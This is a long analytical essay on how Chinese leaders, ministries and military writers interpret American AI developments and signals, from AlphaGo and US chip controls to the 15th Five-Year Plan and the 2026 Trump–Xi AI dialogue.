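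By 1969 the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the party, had wrecked China's foreign policy bureaucracy. Mao feared a Soviet attack and ordered an ambush of Soviet troops on the border, expecting Moscow to back down. Instead, the Soviets opened a second front and made veiled nuclear threats. According to Jost, Soviet records from before the ambush contain no sign of a coming Soviet attack. Jost writes in the book's introduction that Chinese diplomats had quietly questioned how serious the Soviet threat was, but the institutions kept their doubts from reaching Mao effectively.

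The comparison makes it harder to blame the error of 1969 on Mao's personality alone, but it can't fully isolate the effect of the institutions. In 1962 China was suffering from the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign, so he had good reason to be cautious whatever his diplomats told him.

Deng Xiaoping had not repaired the damage when he invaded Vietnam in February 1979. Officers who expected the army to struggle were reluctant to speak up in formal meetings, and Deng got most of his good information through informal channels in January, after he had committed to the invasion. When he visited Washington that month, Jimmy Carter discouraged the invasion, including in a one-on-one meeting as vivid as any that Yarhi-Milo describes, but Deng went ahead.

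In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan Island, and the EP-3's crew landed in China. The military told President Jiang Zemin that the American plane had suddenly changed direction. He detained the crew, believing Washington would apologize. Jost blames the Chinese pilot's dangerous flying and argues that diplomats and civilian intelligence officials did little to correct the military's account. Jost (2024) writes in *China after Mao* that Jiang's information was inaccurate because agencies did not check one another, whereas Deng's was incomplete because officials were afraid of him.

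Mastro thinks Jost sometimes gives bureaucracies too much credit. Jost's cases assume that officials had the right answer and that the leader would have used it. But officials also have incomplete information, and leaders can misread accurate reports, a problem Yarhi-Milo studies.

Combining the two theories gives predictions that neither gives alone. Siloed institutions should produce the clearest examples of organizational expertise, because each agency reasons from its own subject and no other agency corrects it. The pattern should be weaker in fragmented institutions, because frightened officials will reason from the leader's beliefs. If historians ever obtain reports on American AI from several Chinese ministries, they could check whether the reports differ by ministry or all resemble Xi's speeches.

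Chen's article shows a little of both. As translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, it begins with Xi's views on AI under eight headings and quotes an instruction traceable to the April 2025 study session. But Chinese ministers routinely quote Xi in public, so these references don't show how candid Chen is in private.

### Xi at the center

*CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, finds that Xi treats loyalty to himself as loyalty to the party, which gives his preferences an outsized influence on policy. *Xi Jinping's Faltering Foreign Policy* (2022), an essay by the China scholar Jude Blanchette, warns that leaders in such systems learn about the world through a small circle of people and depend on them to describe it accurately.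 An article in The Diplomat (2023) argues that Xi still relies on a divided bureaucracy to carry out policy, so observers are wrong to treat everything China does as his personal choice. These accounts are compatible, because a leader can have the final say and still not know what his agencies are doing.

The Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 may be an example. It led Washington to cancel a visit by Secretary of State Antony Blinken that Xi seems to have wanted. Atlantic Council analysts suggest that the PLA officers responsible may have known little about the visit because civilian foreign policy officials were organizing it. CEPA's *What Xi Doesn't Know Might Hurt Him* reports that Rear Admiral Mike Studeman, who ran the US Office of Naval Intelligence, said a few months later that there were "strong indications" that Xi did not know everything his security forces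 were doing. Studeman did not publish the evidence for his judgment, and the analysts' explanation of the balloon is also an inference.

Jost (2023), in *The Bad Advice Plaguing Beijing's Foreign Policy*, judged that Xi's system was siloed but had not become as fragmented as Mao's. He thought a return to Mao's system would require major changes, such as suspending bodies like the party's Foreign Affairs Commission, removing senior diplomats and defense officials from them, or moving decisions to forums that excluded those officials.

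Some events since then are worrying by that standard. Xi's government dismissed its foreign minister, Qin Gang, in July 2023 and its defense minister, Li Shangfu, that October. The party expelled He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, in October 2025, and the authorities placed the other vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, under investigation in January 2026. Removing officials doesn't abolish the positions that give access to Xi, so these events don't establish that the institutions have become fragmented. But they do give the remaining officers a reason to be careful about what they tell him.

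AI is a difficult subject for a siloed government because the same American model can be a commercial product, a hacking tool and an object of export policy. If State Security tells Xi that Mythos is a weapon, it would help to have the report challenged by an engineer who knows the model's limits and a diplomat who knows why Anthropic restricted it. Xi chairs a National Security Commission that could bring such people together, but its discussions are secret. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen called for closer coordination between departments on AI security. He may think coordination is lacking, though ministers often make such appeals.

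None of this makes China unique. Mastro suggests that Trump, too, fits Jost's description of a leader who weakens a bureaucracy he distrusts.

### Open sources

Much of what China needs to know about American AI is public, which is the best reply to this gloomy account. American companies publish test results, safety reports and prices, and their researchers publish papers. Chinese developers also know American models from using them and competing with them.

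Chinese readers learned about Mythos quickly and in detail. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. Ten days later China Electronics News (2026), an industry newspaper, published an account covering the model's internal code name, the draft blog post that had accidentally exposed it and Anthropic's plan for limited access. The account also repeated an industry comparison to nuclear weapons, two months before Zhou's speech. A center at Fudan University in Shanghai has relayed Anthropic's figures on the share of the company's merged code that Claude writes, which exceeded 80 percent by May 2026.

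Technical information may also reach leaders with less distortion than political information when officials are afraid to report bad news. An engineer who reports that an American model scored 20 points higher than a Chinese one is unlikely to be accused of disloyalty, especially after Xi told the Politburo to recognize the gaps, and other engineers can repeat the test. This is an inference about how such a system should work, since no public document traces a technical report from an institute to Xi.

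However, information that the Chinese government collects does not necessarily reach its leader. In 1969 some Chinese diplomats doubted the Soviet threat, but Mao attacked anyway. Xi also can't learn from public test results whether Washington restricts chips to protect itself or to keep China down. An official who thinks American motives are mostly defensive or commercial would have to contradict the minister of state security, who has publicly described export controls as restrictions imposed in the name of national security. Xi is therefore likely to know more about what American AI can do than about how Americans intend to use it.

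## Which American AI signals appear in Chinese writings

Chinese officers, engineers and scholars publish a great deal about American AI. Their articles show which American signals these specialists noticed and what they concluded from them, but can't show what Xi Jinping believes. One of the best-studied signals is AlphaGo's victory at Go.

### AlphaGo and the "Sputnik moment"

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game that originated in China. The next year it beat the top Chinese player, Ke Jie. Commentators called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment," meaning a rival's achievement that shocks a country into a national effort.

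In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a doctoral dissertation that Columbia University published in March 2025, Xiao tested this story on more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Chinese officers might have written more about AI in those years even if AlphaGo had lost, so Xiao used the synthetic control method. A researcher takes other series that the event shouldn't have affected and finds the weighted mix of them that best matches the series of interest before the event. That mix is then used to estimate what would have happened without the event.

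Suppose military journals published 10, 12 and 14 articles on AI in the three years before the match, and a mix of articles on other subjects had the same counts. If the mix rises to 16 the next year and articles on AI rise to 40, the estimated effect of the match is 24 extra articles.

Xiao found that AlphaGo caused a significant increase in PLA publications on military AI, which supports the view that it was China's Sputnik moment. A closer reading of the texts suggested that the game mattered to the PLA because of what it implied about the U.S. state. In a passage that Patell and Guest quote, Xiao writes that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's capabilities with "broader U.S. state power" and saw private firms' capabilities as an extension of the state's.

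This was a bold inference, since DeepMind was an American-owned company in London that had built AlphaGo for civilian purposes. But Chinese planners had reasons to make it. They had studied the American defense industry closely when they designed military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing on civilian technology for the armed forces, according to The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*. Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders' theories determine what they count as evidence. Likewise, a reader who believes that American companies supply the Pentagon will naturally count a company's breakthrough as a gain for the Pentagon.

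But Xiao's finding is about capabilities. An officer could conclude that AlphaGo made the United States stronger without concluding that Washington planned to use that strength against China.

The Sputnik story also needs correcting, because AlphaGo seems to have accelerated a Chinese interest in AI that was already growing. Synthetic control can separate AlphaGo's effect from trends that affected many subjects, but not easily from the effect of other AI news, which was plentiful in the same months. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, which examines 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, dates the rise in interest to 2015 and 2016. In late 2014, US defense secretary Chuck Hagel introduced the Third Offset, a strategy for preserving America's military lead through new technology, and Chinese defense writers followed it closely. The White House published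 two reports on AI in 2016, and China's own national AI plan followed in July 2017.

The number of articles is also an imperfect measure of alarm, because researchers write about what they can get money to study. Two Chinese research funds, one of them linked to the military, supported the most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles. That article explained how AlphaGo worked and what its methods might do for military decision-making. Its co-author Hu Xiaofeng, of the PLA's National Defence University, argued elsewhere that an army that is behind in machinery or information systems can catch up over time, but said of AI, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up."

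A few authors disagreed. In 2022 Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that adopting AI on the basis of vague understanding and maximum imagination could bring confusion and disorder to the Chinese military. Such caution was rare among the 140 articles, partly because the researchers searched for titles containing the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military," and people who choose such titles tend to be enthusiasts.

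### ChatGPT and the models of 2026

Evidence about later demonstrations is weaker. *The US Factor* includes ChatGPT among the American advances that shocked Chinese strategists, but the 140 articles it examines end in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared on 30 November of that year. The articles can therefore hardly support the claim, though it may well be right.

The evidence about the strongest models of 2026 comes from a handful of civilian texts. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, cited Claude Mythos as a cyber danger, while Li, at an institute that studies foreign governments, interpreted Anthropic's limits on access to it as an attempt to build an exclusive club. Hu, who writes about military command systems, had earlier seen AlphaGo as a breakthrough for command decisions. Each author interpreted an American model in terms of the subject that he or his organization knew best. The organizational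 expertise hypothesis would predict this pattern, but three hand-picked authors are a very small test.

### American strategy documents

AlphaGo told Chinese readers about American abilities. For American plans, they turned to documents.

Some Chinese strategists thought the Third Offset was meant to strengthen conventional deterrence, and others thought it was meant to keep an advantage over China and Russia. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the United States and other leading military powers were trying to widen the gap with potential opponents. Several authors saw the 2016 White House reports as signals that Washington intended to make AI a national strategy.

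The United States was by far the main foreign example in this literature. Ninety of the 140 articles mentioned it, and it was named more often than all other countries combined. The words that most often appeared next to its name included "publishes" and "proposes," which suggests that the authors were following what Americans wrote about their plans as well as what they built.

The Chinese government also read the White House reports. Foreign analysts have noticed strong similarities between them and China's July 2017 plan, from broad objectives to specific recommendations. The administration that issued the reports had left office by then, so Beijing may have borrowed from a strategy whose sponsors could no longer carry it out.

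Americans then treated China's plan as evidence of its ambitions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017, the year of the plan. The US intelligence community still relies on the plan's 2030 target. Officials in each country may therefore have treated the other's planning documents as proof of ambition, including ambitions that one country had partly copied from the other.

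These writings count against the capabilities thesis, at least in its simple form. Chinese military authors inferred American plans largely from published strategies rather than from American computing power. But public articles, like the American Annual Threat Assessment, probably overrepresent public documents.

### Chip controls and the Five-Year Plan

The collection of 140 articles ends less than three months after the Biden administration imposed chip controls in October 2022, so it is of little use for judging how military authors interpreted the controls.

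Policy scholars were studying "chokepoint" technologies, which other countries could cut off, well before 2022. In 2019 the National Natural Science Foundation of China funded dozens of researchers under six lead scholars to work on the subject. Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* describes this work and traces China's pursuit of self-reliance in semiconductors to a 1986 government plan. Earlier American pressure and this long-standing policy had therefore prepared Chinese readers to see the 2022 controls as part of a pattern.

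The best evidence of an official response is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy from 2026 to 2030. China's legislature passed it on 12 March 2026 and the government published it the next day, as MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short essays on the plan, Kendra Schaefer argues that the chip controls pushed Beijing to get more out of the hardware it already has. She points to three measures:

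- A national computing network would send work to data centers with spare capacity.
- Central planners would stop local governments from building data centers that nobody needs.
- More organizations would move to large public cloud services, which use scarce chips more efficiently than many small data centers can. China's cloud utilization rate is about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States.

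Paul Triolo adds in the same collection that the previous plan, which officials drafted before Washington imposed its sweeping controls, put less emphasis on breaking technological bottlenecks.

The plan is good evidence that Beijing noticed the controls, but poor evidence of what it concluded about American intentions. Officials would try to use chips sparingly whether they thought Washington wanted to cripple China or only to guard its own military lead. In EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the opening chapter warns that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats" and that rivalry between major countries is growing more intense. The plan's account of the international environment never names the United States, though most Chinese officials would know which country it meant.

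Xiao's dissertation suggests another way to interpret the controls. In a separate paper, Xiao argues that states often impose sanctions when their leverage is about to disappear, and gives the American semiconductor controls as an example. A Chinese official who accepted this theory would see the controls as a sign of China's progress as well as of American hostility. The theory also implies a cycle in which restrictions give China a stronger reason to become independent, and its progress gives Washington a reason to restrict more while it still can. American decisions to loosen some chip sales since 2025 don't fit this pattern easily.

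### Talk of a race

Chinese authors also discuss what Americans believe about AI. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di compares the American pursuit of AI to a quest for divine enlightenment. Di writes that Americans seek "the singularity," the moment when machines surpass human abilities, and fear that China might get there first. An observer who accepts this account could explain American chip controls by that fear, without assuming that Washington wants to destroy China.

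In September 2018 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an influential government think tank, published a white paper that urged Beijing to avoid an AI arms race, according to CNAS (2019).

Chinese military authors mostly worried about being behind. In the 140 articles, they expressed admiration for American AI and concentrated on narrowing the gap, while American politicians talked about losing a lead. Some even thought China trailed Israel and Russia in the practical military use of AI. This may be changing. Meicen Sun told MIT FutureTech that five years ago Chinese science policymakers still felt they were catching up with the United States, and many researchers noticed more confidence in the new plan.

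The plan's drafters want China to win the "strategic initiative in fierce international competition." Martin Chorzempa notes in the DigiChina collection that this language resembles that of the 2025 American AI Action Plan, which sets a goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. Both governments also support open-source models and promise to speed up AI development. These similarities don't establish that the Chinese drafters were responding to the American plan, because two governments that want economic growth and military power could easily arrive at similar plans.

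The table shows which American AI signals each group of authors cites. A missing response in the table may only mean that nobody has studied the right texts.

| American signal | Military and defense-industry authors | Policy scholars and civilian officials | Official plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking demonstrations | AlphaGo, as evidence of American power and a model for command systems | Claude Mythos, as a cyber danger or as the basis of an exclusive club | The Five-Year Plan came out before Mythos did |
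| Chip controls | Little evidence, since the 140 articles end in 2022 | Research on chokepoint technologies, funded since 2019 | Self-reliance and more efficient use of chips |
| Strategy documents | The Third Offset and the White House reports of 2016, as evidence of American aims | Policy analysts wrote some of the same 140 articles | The 2017 plan closely resembles the White House reports |
| Talk of a race or of superintelligence | Wang Li attributes belief in an AI arms race to the leading military powers | Di sees a quest for the singularity mixed with fear of China | "Fierce international competition," with no rival named |

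### Do China's leaders believe in a race to superintelligence?

Many American officials assume that China's leaders want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence. Others think those leaders mainly want to spread useful AI through the economy. Both groups find support in the Five-Year Plan.

Johnson (2025) concludes that China's party-state considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) both attainable and necessary, and cites Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Johnson argues that observers who call the Communist Party pragmatic about AI, and therefore indifferent to AGI, misunderstand how the Chinese system divides the work. The state builds computing centers, pays for research and sets standards, and expects companies such as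 Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products at scale.

The plan offers some support. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) identifies it as the first major national policy document to mention AGI. The plan also includes a proposal to explore building very large computing clusters, which developers need to train the strongest models.

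Wu's statement is weaker evidence than Johnson suggests, because Alibaba sells cloud computing and profits when customers expect AI to become very powerful. Treating Wu's ambition as the party's also repeats the inference PLA researchers made about DeepMind. The inference is safer about Chinese companies, because they answer to the party more than American companies answer to Washington, but it could still be wrong.

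Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI to both industry constraints and government policy. Brookings' congressional testimony names DeepSeek and Alibaba as companies that talk about AGI but describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in efficient models, adoption, and AI in the physical world.

Most of the Five-Year Plan's AI provisions fit this description. By Chorzempa's count, the text mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan. VandeHei describes a smaller increase, about fivefold. Many of the provisions promote "AI+," a program to put AI into science, industry, culture, public services and government. VandeHei describes the goal as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. The plan is much more tentative about AGI, which it describes as something to "explore." Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the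 DigiChina collection, calls official signals on AGI sparse but finds it telling that there are any. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so the plan's reference to it is slightly ambiguous.

Leaders who believed in superintelligence but lacked the chips to pursue it would probably also focus on adoption. Brookings lists limited access to computing power and capital among the causes of China's approach. The emphasis on adoption therefore has a likelihood ratio fairly close to 1 and should change an observer's mind only a little.

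How Beijing distributes its scarce chips is a better indicator. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest would have good reason to concentrate its computing power in one or two leading laboratories. The plan instead promotes leasing and government purchases of computing services, and aims to lower computing costs for small and medium-sized companies. These measures make less sense if Beijing believes it is in a sprint. The very large clusters are evidence that it does, but the plan only proposes to explore them. Beijing could also have secret programs that no public plan would mention.

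On balance, the published evidence suggests that Beijing's main goal is wide economic use of AI, with AGI as a possibility it wants to keep open. Janes reports that the plan also gives priority to what the PLA calls "intelligentized" warfare, but armed forces can want AI for drones and command systems without expecting a superintelligence.

This conclusion concerns official policy in March 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos less than four weeks after the legislature approved the plan, and AI has advanced a lot since then. AlphaGo sent Chinese military researchers rushing to study AI, so the models of 2026 may have changed some minds in Beijing about superintelligence. New decisions about who gets the chips would be better evidence of such a change than speeches by technology executives.

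### Would Beijing notice and believe American restraint?

How seriously China's leaders take superintelligence also affects how much reassurance they need. Patell and Guest, who are concerned about a preventive attack on the United States, define restraint as deciding not to threaten other countries' survival, even if powerful AI would make doing so easy.

Their model shows how much a possible change in American aims matters. Let *p* be the probability that a restrained United States turns aggressive by the time it has an overwhelming advantage, *c* the harm a war would do to China, and *V* the harm an aggressive United States with that advantage would do. China is better off not attacking as long as *p* is no greater than *c/V*. If losing its sovereignty would be 20 times as bad as a war, Beijing would have to believe that the chance of American aggression was at most 5 percent, which no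 president could easily promise about his successors.

The calculation assumes that the United States will certainly gain the advantage, but Beijing may doubt this. If it puts the chance of an American advantage at 25 percent, the highest acceptable value of *p* rises from 5 percent to 20 percent. If it puts the chance at 5 percent, it has no reason to attack even if it is sure that the United States would be aggressive. Chinese leaders who care mainly about factories and hospitals would therefore be fairly easy to reassure. Beijing would be harder to reassure if it believed American officials who insist that superintelligence is near and will decide everything.

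Beijing would probably notice restraint if Washington put it in writing. Chinese defense writers have followed American strategy documents for a decade. *The US Factor* argues that American rules on military AI could influence China's because Chinese strategists study and copy American practice. Patell and Guest suggest several documents that could state this restraint, including a policy against striking first with AI weapons and instructions to American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Congress could also demand more say over covert action and the use of force.

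Chinese readers might still draw the wrong conclusion. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons, other countries could take the change as a hint that the Pentagon had discovered new AI capabilities. The AlphaGo case makes this worry more plausible, because military researchers who saw a Go-playing program as a sign of American state power could easily see a new Pentagon directive the same way, even one about restraint.

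Companies also make American promises harder to believe. Patell and Guest address the objection that their proposals mostly bind the government, while private companies build the AI. Citing Xiao, they reply that rivals may see the two as closely linked whether or not they are. But that perception weakens a promise that covers only the government. An officer who regards Google and OpenAI as parts of American power will not be satisfied with a promise about the Pentagon and will want to know what the companies are building. Li's suspicion of the limits on Mythos suggests that restraint by companies may not reassure such readers either.

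The most convincing measures, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would make aggression impossible or likely to fail. One example is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. China would have to check that the limits were real, that such weapons made up a large enough share of the American arsenal, and that neither side could fool the sensors. For AI, China would need to confirm that the systems it knows about can't or won't help threaten it, and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. The second is especially hard to prove, and might require China to track large amounts of computing power inside the United States.

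Different people in Beijing would have to be convinced of different things. Engineers and military researchers would judge whether inspections worked, and they may be open to the idea despite knowing the difficulties. CNAS reports that a senior scholar at a PLA think tank privately supported something like arms control for AI in cybersecurity and military robots, but thought it would be uniquely difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and "cannot be monitored easily."

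Diplomats would be better placed to judge whether American aims were staying the same. Patell and Guest think regular talks could help them do so, since each meeting gives the other side new evidence. The Ministry of State Security may be the hardest to convince, because its minister writes about the United States as a source of threats and would look for a trick. Xi would have to hear a favorable judgment from at least some of these people and trust it over the ministry's objections. A private assurance from an American president might influence him directly, even though a president could easily give one without meaning it.

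AI systems may eventually help interpret American signals. CSET reports that the PLA is interested in AI systems that process huge volumes of open-source data to support strategic decisions, and warns that relying on AI to interpret world events could complicate signaling and crisis management. Such a system would have access to American speeches about winning the AI race but might have no record of what a president told Xi in private.

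## The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026 as a test

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Reagan and Gorbachev took two and a half years to hold four summits. If the selective attention thesis describes the present rivalry, Trump should have come to trust Xi more as they spent time together, while American intelligence agencies kept their opinion of China. The leaders often spoke warmly in 2026 and some intelligence assessments were wary, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone's views changed, especially about AI.

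### Beijing in May

The two governments staged Trump's visit as a reunion of old friends, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On the last day, Xi showed Trump around Zhongnanhai, the closed compound where the Communist Party's leaders work, and promised him seeds from roses Trump had admired. At a banquet, Xi said China's "great rejuvenation," the party's main slogan, could go "hand in hand" with making America great again. He also warned Trump that mishandling Taiwan could be extremely dangerous.

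Other parts of the American government were much less friendly. In the weeks before the trip, the State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that had helped Iran strike American forces. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of stealing advanced AI from American companies on an "industrial scale." The *Washington Post* reported an intelligence assessment that China was using the war in Iran to gain ground on the United States. Only the last of these is a judgment by intelligence analysts, since sanctions are policy and Kratsios works for Trump.

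Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that after the summit, Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by To Vima (2026) interpreted Beijing's talk of "strategic stability" as Xi's attempt to make Trump more predictable for the rest of his term and beyond.

AI got less attention than trade, but the visit helped start official talks about it. A center at Fudan University thought the meeting had made dialogue on AI more pragmatic. But a week before the September summit, the timing, participants and agenda of the AI talks were still unsettled, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

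### The September agreement

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue during trade talks just before Xi arrived in Washington. China's Commerce Ministry announced the session on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments referred to the "next" exchange when they then announced the dialogue because this first session had already taken place.

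Each government published its own version of what the leaders had agreed to. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
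| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology as a whole, so the American name is not evidence that the two governments agreed to discuss machines that surpass humans. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If Xi did agree, his officials still used "AI", both throughout the Chinese text and in a foreign ministry spokesman's remarks two days later.

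The channel would let each government alert the other to serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made it a priority in the talks before the summit, but nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what an alert would contain, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

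According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump accepted the channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), he had also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The agreement gave the two governments a place to talk and a way to send warnings, but neither promised to restrict its companies, its armed forces or its models. A president who opposes regulation could sign it without changing his mind, and so could a Chinese leader who wants more regulation, since Beijing treats the dialogue as one forum among several. When asked whether it would be enough, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the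 main channel for governing AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Shenzhen and the November deadline

On 10 November Bessent said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its rule on Chinese companies' remote access to American chips. Three people then gave different accounts of what the leaders had said about AI.

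Xi's version is the most general. He called for more communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The summary reports Trump saying that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence," but it includes nothing he said about AI.

Trump told NBC that the leaders thought it was good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. He may have meant that he would accept a few rules agreed with China, but not many rules or global ones.

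Bessent's account is much more specific. The day after the meeting, he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither Xinhua's summary nor Trump's remarks to NBC confirm this. Xi may have agreed to it at the meeting, or Bessent may have described Xi's general statement about human control as a military commitment.

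Bessent also described the commitment in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later in the interview that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Under the second version, a general could approve an attack and leave AI to choose every target in it. A written text would settle which version the leaders meant, and analysts in both countries could check behavior against it.

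It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned, who attended, or what it produced. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming. Neither Xinhua's summary of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a session. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange.

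### What the leaders said about each other

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they were "never going to have a problem" as long as they were both in charge. He called Xi "my friend" and spoke of their "very special relationship." Xi told Trump that his efforts "will go down in history." Xi had also met Trump at the airport, which Ng reports he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump had met Xi at the airport in September.

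Trump came closest to publicly judging Chinese intentions in his remark about himself and Xi being in charge. The remark fits the subjective credibility hypothesis well, because he based his prediction on the two leaders knowing each other and not on China's forces, laws or AI program. If he meant it, the reassurance will last only as long as both men stay in office.

But Trump was speaking to Xi in person, in opening remarks that both governments expected reporters to hear, so he had reason to flatter him. Chamberlain had little reason to flatter Hitler in letters to his sister. No comparable private record is available for Trump or Xi.

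The record also doesn't show what Trump thought of Xi before the meetings, so a historian can't use it to show that they improved his opinion. The friendly language was already there in May, and the two countries had reached a truce over export controls in October 2025. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, describes Trump as remarkably warm toward Xi in September despite the trade war he had escalated the year before. The truce could explain that warmth just as well as the meetings could.

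Trump's public position on AI shifted slightly, from reluctance about guardrails in September to accepting minimal ones in November. A conversation with Xi might have contributed, but so might domestic calls for tighter regulation, which prominent people in technology and politics had been making since before the September summit. Trump could also support guardrails without trusting China, and might even want them because he distrusts it.

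Xi's position hardly changed. He raised human control at a conference in July, then raised it again in September and November. This consistency suggests a prepared message, which is poor evidence of what he thinks of Trump. His welcome at the airport is also poor evidence, because it took little effort and a leader who planned to exploit Trump's liking for him would have had at least as much reason to go.

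Bessent does not fit well with any claim that personal contact makes officials trusting. He had negotiated with Chinese officials before the September summit and traveled to Shenzhen for the next one. Yet in the same CNBC interview he called Chinese AI models "dangerous," said that keeping a technological lead was the best defense against them, and described his own view of the relationship as "very realistic." Bargaining over tariffs may not create the same attachment as touring a garden, or Bessent may have started with a different opinion of China, as Weinberger did of the Soviet Union.

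### The intelligence leaked in September

On 25 September, the last day of Xi's visit to Washington, CNN reported a leaked American intelligence assessment about Chinese help for Iran. According to the summary in *Trump’s Dictator Love-In Hit by Jaw-Dropping Intel Leak* (Palmer, 2026), Chinese groups had supplied satellite images and other intelligence that improved Iran's aim. Iranian strikes had hit American bases, including one in Jordan where three service members died in July. American officials told CNN they did not know whether Beijing was directing the groups or just letting them act.

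The assessment was not about AI, but the official response to it is relevant to how Trump judged China. A US official told Palmer that, "as the president stated," no outside help was increasing Iran's ability to target Americans, which contradicts the assessment as CNN described it. This looks like a small modern version of the pattern in the archives, with the president and the analysts disagreeing and an official citing the president.

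There are good reasons not to make much of it. Trump was describing the effect of the help, not China's intent. The official was speaking during a state visit, when calling the guest's country an accomplice would have been awkward whatever the president believed. It is also unknown whether Trump read the assessment.

The leak is an even weaker test of the organizational expertise hypothesis. Analysts described what Chinese groups had done and were careful not to infer Beijing's intentions from it. The assessment reported in May also concerned conduct, namely China's use of the Iran war. If anything, both look more like the evidence that the behavior thesis expects people to use.

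Leaked reports are a biased sample of intelligence, because someone chose to leak them. Both leaked assessments reached the press around a summit, when they would embarrass Trump most. An assessment that China was behaving well, or a dull table of Chinese chip stocks, would have been much less tempting to leak. The two assessments also covered different questions, so they can't show that analysts held the same opinion in May and September. The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment can't either, because analysts finished it before the first summit. The 2027 edition may allow a rough comparison, although staff cuts could change it as much as events in China do.

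### Predictions and observations

The theory predicts more than a friendly president and gloomy analysts. The table separates its main predictions from what is on the public record.

| Prediction | Observed in 2026 | Not observed | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump judges Chinese intentions more favorably after meeting Xi | Warm public words at all three meetings | His private opinion before and after | Courtesy; a wish to keep the trade truce |
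| Trump gives his impression of Xi as a reason | His remark about the two of them being in charge | An AI decision that he justified by trusting Xi | Flattery in a negotiation |
| Xi judges American intentions more favorably after meeting Trump | Praise for Trump and a welcome at the airport | His private opinion before and after | A host's prestige; a wish for a more predictable Trump |
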